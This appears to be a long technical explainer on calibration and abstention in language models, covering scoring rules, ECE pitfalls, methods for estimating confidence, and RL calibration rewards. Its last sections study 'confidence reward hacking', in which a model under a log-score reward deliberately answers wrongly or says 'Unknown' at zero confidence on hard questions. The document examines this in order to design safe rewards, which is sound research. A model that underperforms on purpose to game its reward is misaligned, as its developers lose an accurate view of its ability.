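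The Brier score also has a direct connection to the threshold t. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, points out that proper scoring rules are mixtures of scores at individual thresholds. For the Brier score the mixture is an even one. Take the version of the test that gives credit t for abstaining, count an answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and average the result over every threshold from 0 to 1. The average equals

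(1 + accuracy − Brier score) / 2

which is 0.635 for A, 0.68 for B and 0.725 for C. A designer who doesn't know what threshold users will need can therefore treat the Brier score as an average over all of them. Half of the weight falls on thresholds below 50%, though, and only a tenth on those above 90%, so it is a weak guide for uses in which errors are very costly.

Every measure in the table has a weakness. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% gets a Brier score of about 0.05, far better than C's, although its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Brier scores should therefore appear next to accuracy. The log score becomes infinite if a model is wrong once at 100% confidence. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so C would keep its 0.81 if it reported 51% and 49% instead of 90% and 30%.

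### How grouping and sample size change ECE

ECE also depends on how the tester groups the answers, and wide groups can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a model reports 90% confidence on half of its answers and gets 70% of them right, and reports 30% on the other half and gets 50% right. With two groups, its ECE is 0.20. If the tester puts all the answers in one group, average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so the ECE is zero.

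Narrow groups create the opposite problem, since accuracy in a small group varies by chance. These chance differences don't cancel, because ECE adds up their absolute sizes. Consider a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. With 100 answers, its measured ECE would average about 0.10 using ten groups and about 0.14 using twenty. With ten groups, the average falls to about 0.04 for 500 answers and about 0.01 for 10,000. A difference between ECEs of 0.03 and 0.05 on a few hundred questions may therefore be due to chance.

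Ravikumar recommends that leaderboards either specify their grouping method or show that their results hold under several methods. He notes that the Brier and log scores need no groups. Both scores still vary by chance on small tests, but they aren't consistently biased in one direction as ECE is.

Abstentions complicate comparisons under any of these measures. A model that answers only when it is confident tends to look better calibrated for that reason alone. In the SimpleQA results that Ravikumar rescored, the share of unanswered questions ranged from 0.9% to 75.3%. He argues that calibration figures are strictly comparable only between models with the same coverage (the share of questions they answer), and that testers should always report coverage with those figures.

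### Stating the rule in the question

In February 2026, Kalai and his co-authors tested whether an open rubric would make a method for reducing hallucinations look worthwhile to a developer. Their method, a consistency check, abstains when a third call finds that a model's two answers disagree. They ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the full SimpleQA test, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, for about $2,800 in total.

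In one condition the models saw only the question. In the other, the researchers also showed them the credit for abstaining, with thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0, they told the models never to abstain, and the check couldn't abstain either, so the third call picked the better of the two answers. Each cell below gives the average score per question, first without the check and then with it.

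| Model | Rule unstated, L = 0 | Rule unstated, L = 1 | Rule stated, L = 0 | Rule stated, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

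The check lowered every model's score on ordinary accuracy but raised every model's score when the scoring rule was stated and L = 1. Under the stated rule, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 0.46 to 0.55. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics give developers a consistent reason to adopt such methods, while accuracy with an unstated rule discourages their use.

The table also shows that a penalty is enough to reverse the incentive. With L = 1, the check helped all four models even when nobody had told them the rule. Its success at L = 0 under the stated rule provides little evidence about abstention, because the check served a different purpose there.

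Stating the rule also raised every model's score at L = 1 before the check was added. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, it helped about as much as the check did, without the check's two extra model calls. It also made accuracy comparisons fairer. Claude Opus 4.5 trailed Grok 4 by 12 points on ordinary accuracy but by only 3 when both were told to guess, so most of the original gap seems to have come from Claude's greater willingness to abstain.

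The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at L = 3 and L = 9, which means they were right on fewer than 75% of the questions they chose to answer at L = 3 and fewer than 90% at L = 9. The check also improved their scores at these penalties.

Kalai's group calls the experiment stylised and doesn't present it as a controlled comparison between models, since it used default settings and didn't equalise costs. Three of the paper's four authors work or have worked at OpenAI. The experiment shows how adding the check would improve a developer's score, but it cannot show whether developers would respond to that incentive.

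### Whether models follow a stated threshold

An open rubric is meant to test whether a model adjusts its caution to the stakes. Moon, an independent researcher, argues that a rise in abstention doesn't prove that it does, because the model may be reacting to the wording. His preprint tests 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on short factual questions. He used the rule from the Nature experiment, with and without an extra line that told the model to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". The table shows the share of questions on which the models abstained, and includes two of the larger models he tested.

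| | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12, without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Average of 12, with the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, without the extra line | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B, with the extra line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| OLMo 2 32B, without the extra line | 6% | 40% | 36% | 37% |
| OLMo 2 32B, with the extra line | 90% | 97% | 98% | 98% |

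The extra line raised the average abstention rate at t = 0.75 from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed the rate with the line, and lowered it by 5.5 points without the line. At 93%, the rate had little room to rise further, but Qwen3-14B's rate had plenty of room and rose by only about 3 points. Other wordings also changed the rate. A request for a brief reply at the same threshold cut the small models' abstention rate to 9%, and permission to abstain with no threshold raised it to 55%.

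Some of the small models' decisions were also inconsistent. A model that declines a question at a low threshold should decline it at every higher one, unless the instruction changes its estimate of how likely it is to be right. One version broke this pattern on 40% of the questions, though the average was 13.5%.

Moon then showed each small model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain, so the model didn't have to estimate its own chances. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but on ordinary questions, with no probability stated, their abstention still barely changed with the threshold. Evidently, a model that can apply a probability it is given won't necessarily apply its own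 estimate.

These results don't transfer directly to frontier models, which Moon did not test. The four frontier models in the Nature experiment did respond to the threshold, but other evidence on large models is mixed. Moon cites Kumaran and colleagues (2026), who found that large models abstained more as the threshold rose but departed from the rule. For example, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

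Moon's criticism applies most strongly to evaluations that report only how often a model abstains. An open rubric that also counts points would have revealed the problem, since at t = 0.75, without the extra line, all 12 small versions scored below a model that never answers. He recommends that testers report the abstention rate, how decisions change with the threshold, and which questions the model answers.

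A tester could also collect the model's confidence in each answer and apply the threshold outside the model, which guarantees that coverage never rises as the threshold rises. In Moon's test, this method beat the extra line at t = 0.5 for all 12 versions, but it required labelled questions to correct the confidences first. When Moon fitted the correction on one set of questions and applied it to a harder set, the method did worse than the extra line at t = 0.75.

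### Other objections

Kalai and colleagues raise the objection that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a test without a stated rule is closer to ordinary use. A model that does well when the scoring rule is stated might still guess when someone asks about the dose of a medicine. They suggest that tests with hidden penalties suited to each context could measure whether a model recognises how serious an error would be, but acknowledge that assessing different harms is difficult. A designer could use both kinds of test, since they measure different abilities.

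They also describe the division into correct, wrong and abstained as deliberately simple. It has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1962, but check". Ravikumar limits his proposal to questions with a single checkable answer. He calls long answers and multi-step tasks an open problem, and says much of the unreliability of deployed models occurs in them.

Another objection is that developers have already reduced hallucinations through post-training, without any change to the main benchmarks. Ravikumar accepts that this has helped, but replies that it doesn't remove the incentive to guess. He cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found that training for reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average. That figure comes from only two pairs of models, so it is weak support for his claim that benchmark reform is necessary. He says he would consider reform a complement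 to training, and no longer a requirement, if post-training alone brought the error rate below 10% on a suitable test of abstention.

Penalties also make grading mistakes more harmful. The MMLU audit that Ravikumar cites found errors in 57% of the virology questions, and he wants designers to correct the answer keys first. Designers also have to define what counts as an abstention. Moon found that his judge model counted 20% of one reasoning model's replies as abstentions, while a simple rule that looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence counted 1%. In a sample of replies labelled by people, the judge model matched the labels 97% of the time and the simple rule 84%. Refusals for safety reasons need a separate category because they don't show what a model knows.

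A model with a good overall score can still serve some groups worse than others. For example, it might abstain much more often on medical questions in Swahili than in English. That is appropriate if it would answer less accurately in Swahili, but unfair if it declines questions it would have answered correctly. Ravikumar therefore recommends reporting abstention rates and accuracy on attempted questions for each group, matched for difficulty.

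Designers disagree about how quickly to change the main scores. OpenAI wants the main scoreboards to change, while Ravikumar would first publish the new scores beside the old ones to preserve comparisons with earlier models. He would make them the main scores once they produce meaningfully different rankings. He also warns that a test requiring a formal "abstain" reply would favour companies that can retrain their models to produce it. He would therefore have the test supply the instruction, but Moon's results show that a single line of instruction can change abstention by 70 points, so the designer would have to fix the wording and publish it with the scores.

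## Obtaining a confidence estimate from a model

A developer who applies the threshold outside the model needs a confidence estimate for each answer. Six kinds of method can supply one without retraining the model. They differ in how much of the model the developer must be able to see and in how many extra calls (requests to the model) they need.

| Method | What the user needs | Extra cost per question |
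|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probabilities of the output tokens | None |
| Stated confidence | Text | None, or one short call |
| Agreement among five samples | Text | Four or five calls |
| Semantic entropy with five samples | Text, and a small model that compares meanings | Four or five calls and up to 20 comparisons |
| Probe | The model's internal activations, and answers already marked right or wrong | One small calculation |
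| Weight uncertainty | The weights and training data | One run for each altered set of weights |

### Token probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a probability as it writes. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, but this penalises longer answers. If every token has a probability of 90%, a three-token answer scores 73% and a ten-token answer scores 35%. Engineers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead, which is 90% for both.

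Another problem is that token probabilities mix uncertainty about meaning with uncertainty about wording, as the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out. When asked for Australia's capital, a model may be almost certain to name Canberra but still split its probability between starting with "Canberra", "It's" or "The capital".

Asking the model a follow-up question avoids much of the wording problem. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) showed models their own answers, asked whether the answers were correct, and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. If "yes" has a probability of 60% and "no" has 20%, the confidence is 60/(60 + 20), or 75%. This method takes one more short call to the model and still requires access to its probabilities.

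### Confidence in words or figures

The simplest method is to ask the model to give its confidence as a percentage along with its answer. Older models tended to give figures that were much too high. Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral on reasoning problems and found a strong tendency to overstate confidence.

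Some newer models still overstate their confidence. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods that use only a model's text. On HotpotQA, the small open model Qwen3-4B answered 26% of questions correctly with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.64, which is consistent with an average stated confidence of about 90%. GPT-5-mini answered 62% correctly with an ECE of 0.12.

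The wording of the request matters a great deal. One prompt asks for several candidate answers and a "none of the above" option, with probabilities that add up to 100%. It cut Qwen3-4B's ECE on HotpotQA from 0.64 to 0.20, possibly because the model had to weigh alternatives. Converting phrases such as "I'm fairly sure" into numbers worked worse than asking for a number. Wang and Zhang warn that stated confidence can reflect a learned style of speaking, so a cautious tone doesn't necessarily mean an answer is doubtful.

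### Agreement and semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers match. If four of five answers agree, the confidence in the majority answer is 80%. The two-answer consistency check that Kalai's group used is a small version of this method. The method requires some randomness in the answers, which users control through a setting called temperature. At a temperature near zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so agreement is weak evidence of confidence.

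Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread across different meanings. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023. A second, smaller model compares the sampled answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

The result is in bits, and higher values mean more disagreement. For the question about Australia's capital, five samples might give these results:

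| Sampled answers | Group sizes | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra five times, in different words | 5 | 0 bits |
| Canberra four times, Sydney once | 4, 1 | 0.72 bits |
| Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne, Perth, Hobart | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.32 bits |

In the middle row, the group of four contributes −0.8 × log₂ 0.8 = 0.26 and the single answer contributes −0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.46.

Five samples allow only seven different scores, so the measure is coarse. It also depends on correct grouping. If the smaller model wrongly separates one paraphrase from four others, the score rises from 0 to 0.72. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) reports that common grouping procedures can give different results if the answers are reordered.

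Semantic entropy is a score for the whole question rather than for a particular answer. In the middle row, it is 0.72 whether the system shows the user Canberra or Sydney, while agreement would give Canberra 80% and Sydney 20%. Semantic entropy also isn't a probability, so a developer has to convert it into one using questions with known answers before measuring its calibration.

### Errors that repeat

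If a model has learned from its training text that Sydney is Australia's capital, all five sampled answers will be Sydney. They form one group, so the entropy is 0 bits, the same as if all five were Canberra. Sampling measures a model's consistency, so it can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample.

The method works best on what Li and Du call confabulations, which are answers that a model produces without enough knowledge and that change arbitrarily between attempts. For example, a model asked five times for a birthday it doesn't know will usually give five different dates. The method works less well when the model gives the same wrong answer each time, as it does with widespread misconceptions and false statements repeated often in the training text.

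An error can escape notice even if the model doesn't make it every time. If a model answers "Sydney" 90% of the time, all five samples will agree on it in 59% of trials, and exactly four will in another 33%. Taking 50 samples would give a more precise estimate of the 90% rate but wouldn't show that Sydney is wrong.

Detecting such errors requires information from outside the model, such as a reference work or another model. Wang and Zhang cite work by Xue and colleagues in which comparing a model's answers with a second model's helped even when the second model was weaker. The comparison can still fail if both models learned the same mistake.

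### After a long chain of reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of the answer tokens then depends on the reasoning as well as the question. If the reasoning ends with "so the bridge must have opened in 1962", the model will give "1962" a very high probability, even if a step in the reasoning was wrong.

The probability a model assigns to its answer after reasoning can be misleading. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 1962 in six runs out of ten and to 1964 in the other four, and the model assigns its conclusion a probability of 99% each time. A user who looks at one run sees 99% confidence in whichever date that run reached. Using the share of runs that reached 1962 gives an estimate of 60%, which includes the uncertainty about which line of reasoning the model will follow.

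Welch and colleagues found this pattern in models that handle both images and text. They measured how well each confidence score ranked right answers above wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B was right 64% of the time and a version trained to reason was right 80% of the time. Answer probability scored 0.43 in the ordinary version and 0.01 in the reasoning version, while agreement among ten samples scored 0.35 and 0.77. But on a test of recognising pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, agreement scored lower in the reasoning version, at 0.22 against 0.53.

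To test the explanation directly, the group took 3,900 answers to questions about pictures, all with reasoning that mentioned the final answer. They masked each mention and recalculated the probability of the same answer. The ordering score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the model's score of 0.50 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Longer reasoning went with lower confidence, so the length of the reasoning didn't explain the overconfidence.

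Text-only models show the effect too. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, tested seven models from 2023 and 2024 on MMLU. Reasoning increased the ECE of token probabilities in five of them, from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o's ECE fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11. ECE rose for all seven on questions where the model chose the same option with and without reasoning, so changed answers cannot explain the increase.

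Newer models can settle on an answer long before they finish reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) found that a single sentence of the reasoning usually accounted for most of the shift towards the final answer. The open model gemma-4-26B often reached that point after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets and found that the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the models exploring alternatives and backtracking. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) sketches a proof that stated confidence can rise with longer reasoning while accuracy stays the same. The proof assumes that the model picks an answer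 at the start and never changes it, so it doesn't apply to models that backtrack as Yoon and colleagues describe. A developer should therefore check whether a model considers other answers as it reasons before relying on its stated confidence.

### Probes on internal activations

To build a probe that predicts whether an answer is right, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers, records its internal activations, marks each answer right or wrong, and trains a small classifier to predict those marks from the activations. Once trained, the probe needs no extra model calls. The developer must have access to the activations, which usually means running an open model.

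*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a probe with other methods on Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, using three sets of factual questions. Each method withheld the answers with the lowest confidence, and the researchers set the thresholds so that every method answered the same share of questions, 56% on average. Of the remaining answers, 31.3% were wrong with semantic entropy and 31.5% with the probe, which doesn't need the repeated sampling that semantic entropy does. Average token probability was much weaker. Only 59% of the answers it withheld were wrong, compared with 85% for semantic entropy.

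Probes depend on the model version they were fitted to. When Zhang and colleagues trained the models further for accuracy, Llama's other confidence estimates often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe held up better, but the team had refitted it to each trained model. Probes can also fail on a particular task, as one did on HotpotQA when Damani and his colleagues tested it.

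Some developers train a probe to predict semantic entropy instead of correctness. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), this gives an estimate from a single pass through the model and so avoids most of the computation that sampling requires. Such a probe would presumably still miss errors that the model repeats across samples, because those errors have low semantic entropy. A probe trained on correctness might detect them.

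### Uncertainty in the weights

All these methods treat the trained weights as fixed, although many slightly different sets of weights would fit the training data about equally well. If those sets give different predictions for the same input, the prediction is uncertain. Exploring every set is impossible in a large network, so researchers use approximations.

In an October preprint, *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) propose a method for estimating a model's uncertainty. They start from the trained weights and look for the few directions in which a small change most affects the fit to the training data. They then estimate how far the weights could plausibly move along those directions, draw many altered sets of weights and run the network with each. The spread of the outputs is the uncertainty estimate.

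They tested the method on three networks:

- **A noisy curve.** A network with 2,701 weights learned a simple mathematical function.
- **Concrete strength.** A network with about a million weights predicted the strength of concrete from its ingredients. Using three directions, the method's 90% intervals contained at least 90% of the held-out measurements. The standard Bayesian version reached only about 60% with 50 directions. Edeling and Coveney had added directions until they met the 90% target on those same measurements, so the figure isn't an independent test.
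- **Molecules.** A network with 1.6 million weights wrote chemical formulas as strings of characters. With the original weights, 8,692 of 10,000 strings were valid. With altered weights, the number fell to 6,863 using one direction and 4,435 using three, so larger changes to the weights also damaged the output.

The third network is a kind of language model, but its vocabulary has only 34 tokens and it doesn't answer questions. The experiment measured how the molecules changed, but didn't test whether the uncertainty estimates could identify wrong answers. Edeling and Coveney leave fine-tuned language models to future work. Highfield (2026), who has written with Coveney, says in *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown that the method detects hallucinations in a chatbot.

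Researchers have already applied a related method, Laplace-LoRA, to large language models. It estimates uncertainty only in the small set of weights that a developer adds during fine-tuning, and Edeling and Coveney report that it improves calibration. It still requires access to the weights, so a customer who only receives text cannot use it.

### What a buyer can use with text alone

Wang and Zhang note that many commercial models hide token probabilities and internal activations. A buyer can still use stated confidence, agreement and semantic entropy, or combine them. Their comparison used Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, with 500 questions from each dataset. The table shows average results across three datasets of open-ended questions.

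| Method | AUROC, all four models | ECE, all four models | AUROC, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence in one answer | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Stated confidence in several candidates | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence in one answer, combined over five samples | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| Stated confidence in several candidates, combined over five samples | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
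| DiNCo | 0.82 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| SteerConf | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.79 |

DiNCo adjusts a model's stated confidence in an answer to account for its confidence in competing answers. If a model gives 90% to each of two incompatible answers, the adjusted figure is 50%. DiNCo then averages this figure with the agreement among sampled answers. SteerConf prompts the model with the same question several times, encouraging more or less caution, and lowers the confidence if the answers or percentages change.

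Asking for several candidates in a single request did slightly better on average than semantic entropy, which needs several times as many calls. On GPT-5-mini, the single request was ahead by ten points. Wang and Zhang suggest this model varies its wording more, which makes its answers harder to compare. Repeated errors may also have contributed, but the experiment didn't separate the two causes.

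Sampling usually improved stated confidence, but it can set an accurate model's confidence too low. On CoQA, which asks conversational questions about a passage, GPT-5-mini was right about 96% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.01. Combining five samples raised the ECE to 0.11, probably because a few stray answers lowered the confidence in correct ones. SteerConf's ECE was 0.44, which Wang and Zhang attribute to the model responding too strongly to the most cautious prompt.

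A buyer could therefore start with one request for several candidate answers and their probabilities, then use questions with known answers to test whether extra samples help enough to justify their cost. Sending the calls in parallel limits the delay but doesn't reduce the bill, which grows fastest for models that write long reasoning. The test needs many wrong answers because AUROC compares them with right ones. GPT-5-mini made only about 22 errors on the 500 CoQA questions, too few to settle small differences between methods.

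## Training a model to state calibrated confidence

A developer who can retrain a model can use reinforcement learning to reward it for stating confidence that matches how often its answers are correct. For each question, the model generates reasoning, an answer, and a confidence q between 0 and 1. A program checks the answer against a known one and computes a reward from the result and q. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more likely.

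The model doesn't need to be told the right confidence for each question. Damani and colleagues had their model write 32 outputs per question, and the algorithm reinforced those that received above-average rewards. If about 30% of the answers are right, outputs that state a confidence near 30% receive the highest reward on average, so the model gradually learns to state such figures on questions of that kind.

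### A reward whose best value is p²

Damani and his colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward is correctness minus the squared error of the confidence, so a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being correct, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

When q equals p, the last term is zero and p² remains. The table compares this honest choice with claiming certainty and claiming no confidence.

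| Chance of being right | Honest confidence | 100% confidence | 0% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0 |

When training rewards only correctness, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p whatever confidence the model states, so there is no incentive to state 30% instead of 100%. RLCR adds that incentive. It also still rewards accuracy, because the expected reward for stating a confidence of p is p², which increases with p. If a model has two candidate answers, one 60% likely to be right and the other 30%, the expected rewards are 0.36 and 0.09. But the incentive for calibration is weak at the top of the scale. When an answer is 90% likely to be right, claiming certainty lowers the expected reward by only 0.01.

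### Results on familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani's group trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each accompanied by eight paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, the team had removed one or both of the two relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The main test used 1,000 questions with both relevant paragraphs present. The team also tested the model on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

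For comparison, they trained the same model for correctness alone and then asked it for its confidence. They also trained two add-ons to predict whether that model's answers were right: a classifier built from a second 7-billion-parameter model and a simple probe.

| Training on HotpotQA | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE, six other sets | AUROC, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
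| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness only, plus probe | 63.0% | 0.10 | 0.55 | 53.9% | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, the classifier came close to RLCR's calibration, but using the classifier requires a developer to train and run a second large model. On the unfamiliar datasets, correctness-only training left the model worse calibrated than before any training. RLCR roughly halved the original calibration error on these datasets, and it did better than the classifier mainly at separating right answers from wrong ones.

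An average gap of 21 points is still too wide for anyone to take a stated confidence literally. Damani and his colleagues acknowledge this, and found that the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. The averages also hide large differences between datasets. On CommonsenseQA, the correctness-only model appeared well calibrated by coincidence, because it claimed 85–100% confidence on almost everything and every method got about 90% of the questions right.

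RLCR also asks the model to write a short analysis of its own uncertainty before it states a number. The reward improves calibration much more than the analysis does. When the team told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its outputs shrank from 249 tokens to 113. Adding the analysis to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34.

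The method worked on two other open models, and their accuracy on HotpotQA was within a point of correctness-only training. ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 on OLMo 2 7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 on the newer Qwen3-8B.

### Mathematics and the warm-up

The same group also trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. On three mathematics tests, RLCR cut ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, and accuracy barely changed (72.7% against 72.9%). The separate classifier matched RLCR's calibration and was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

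The model's uncertainty analyses for mathematics were vague and seldom mentioned particular steps, so the team tried a warm-up before the reinforcement learning. They took 500 of the model's solutions, had DeepSeek-R1 write an analysis of each, and trained the model to imitate the results. The warm-up raised AUROC on mathematics to 0.78 and lowered ECE on five unfamiliar datasets from 0.25 to 0.18. But accuracy on those datasets dropped to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the warm-up.

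The team first suspected that the model had forgotten some of its knowledge. When they read its outputs, they found that it often reached the right answer in its reasoning but then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space. Adding a line to the prompt that told it not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from a habit learned in mathematics training, which the team could not have identified from the scores alone.

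### When a deliberate wrong answer pays more

The log score is a proper scoring rule, like the squared error, but adding it to a reward for correctness can give a model an incentive to answer wrongly on purpose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 + ln q and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). A model that does its best and reports its confidence honestly then expects

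p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.3, the expected reward for honesty is −0.31. If the model writes gibberish and states a confidence close to zero, it earns almost 0. Honesty earns more only when p exceeds about 0.65. Doubling the squared-error penalty in RLCR creates a milder form of the same problem, because the expected reward for honesty becomes 2p² − p, which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. In the original RLCR, that reward is p², which is never negative, so a deliberate error cannot earn more.

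Tan and colleagues work out which rewards are safe in general. They write f(q) for the reward of a correct answer at confidence q and g(q) for the reward of a wrong one. A reward is safe if it meets two conditions:

- As q increases, f never falls and g never rises, and the rise in f stands to the fall in g as 1 − q stands to q. This makes honest confidence the best choice.
- At a confidence close to zero, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. This makes the best available answer the best choice.

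RLCR passes because f rises at a rate of 2(1 − q), g falls at a rate of 2q, and both start at 0. The log version fails the second condition because ln q has no lower limit as q approaches zero. The doubled squared error also fails, since a correct answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. Correctness-only training technically passes. Its rewards don't change with q, so it doesn't reward deliberate errors, but it does nothing for calibration either.

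Damani's group had proved a narrower version of this result, for rewards in which the bonus for a correct answer doesn't depend on confidence. They had also tested for the problem. In an artificial game with five possible outcomes, the log version learned to give an invalid answer at 0% confidence nearly every time. On HotpotQA it did not do this, and its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for RLCR. The HotpotQA test supplied all the relevant paragraphs with each question, and a deliberate error is least likely to increase the reward under those conditions.

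Tan and colleagues found the collapse in ordinary datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with each reward and measured its accuracy at each level of difficulty. Their HotpotQA questions again had paragraphs missing.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | Big-Math, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
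| RLCR, squared error doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Squared error alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The pattern fits the theory. With the doubled squared error, the model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy HotpotQA questions but more than half on hard ones, where p is more often below 0.5. The log score, which has a higher break-even point, did more damage. Late in training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

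The loss in accuracy can be hard to notice. On easy Big-Math problems, accuracy was 94% with the log score and 95% with correctness-only training. If a model improves overall during training, its developer may not realise that it has stopped trying to solve the hardest questions. Developers should therefore check accuracy at each level of difficulty whenever the reward depends on stated confidence.

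A developer who prefers the log score can nearly eliminate the incentive for deliberate errors by giving the score less weight. When Tan's group multiplied it by about 0.19, deliberate errors could increase the reward only on questions where the model had less than about a 1.3% chance of success, and accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee good results, however. One reward that met them still reduced accuracy on easy DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%.

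### Choosing which mistakes cost more

That same reward, which the paper calls the Brier-log hybrid, shows that a designer can also choose to penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence. The reward is q for a correct answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Suppose an answer is 70% likely to be right. Compared with stating 70%, stating either 90% or 50% lowers the expected reward by 0.04 under RLCR. Under the hybrid, stating 90% lowers it by 0.13 and stating 50% lowers it by 0.05. Honest confidence earns the highest expected reward under both, but a model that cannot judge its chances exactly will tend to err in the direction that loses less reward.

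Tan and colleagues built rewards that ranged from lenient to harsh on overconfidence. Stated confidence mostly shifted as they expected across datasets and three small models, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where the model often failed to follow the output format. A developer of a medical model could use a harsher reward, as long as it didn't reduce accuracy.

### Averaging over abstention thresholds

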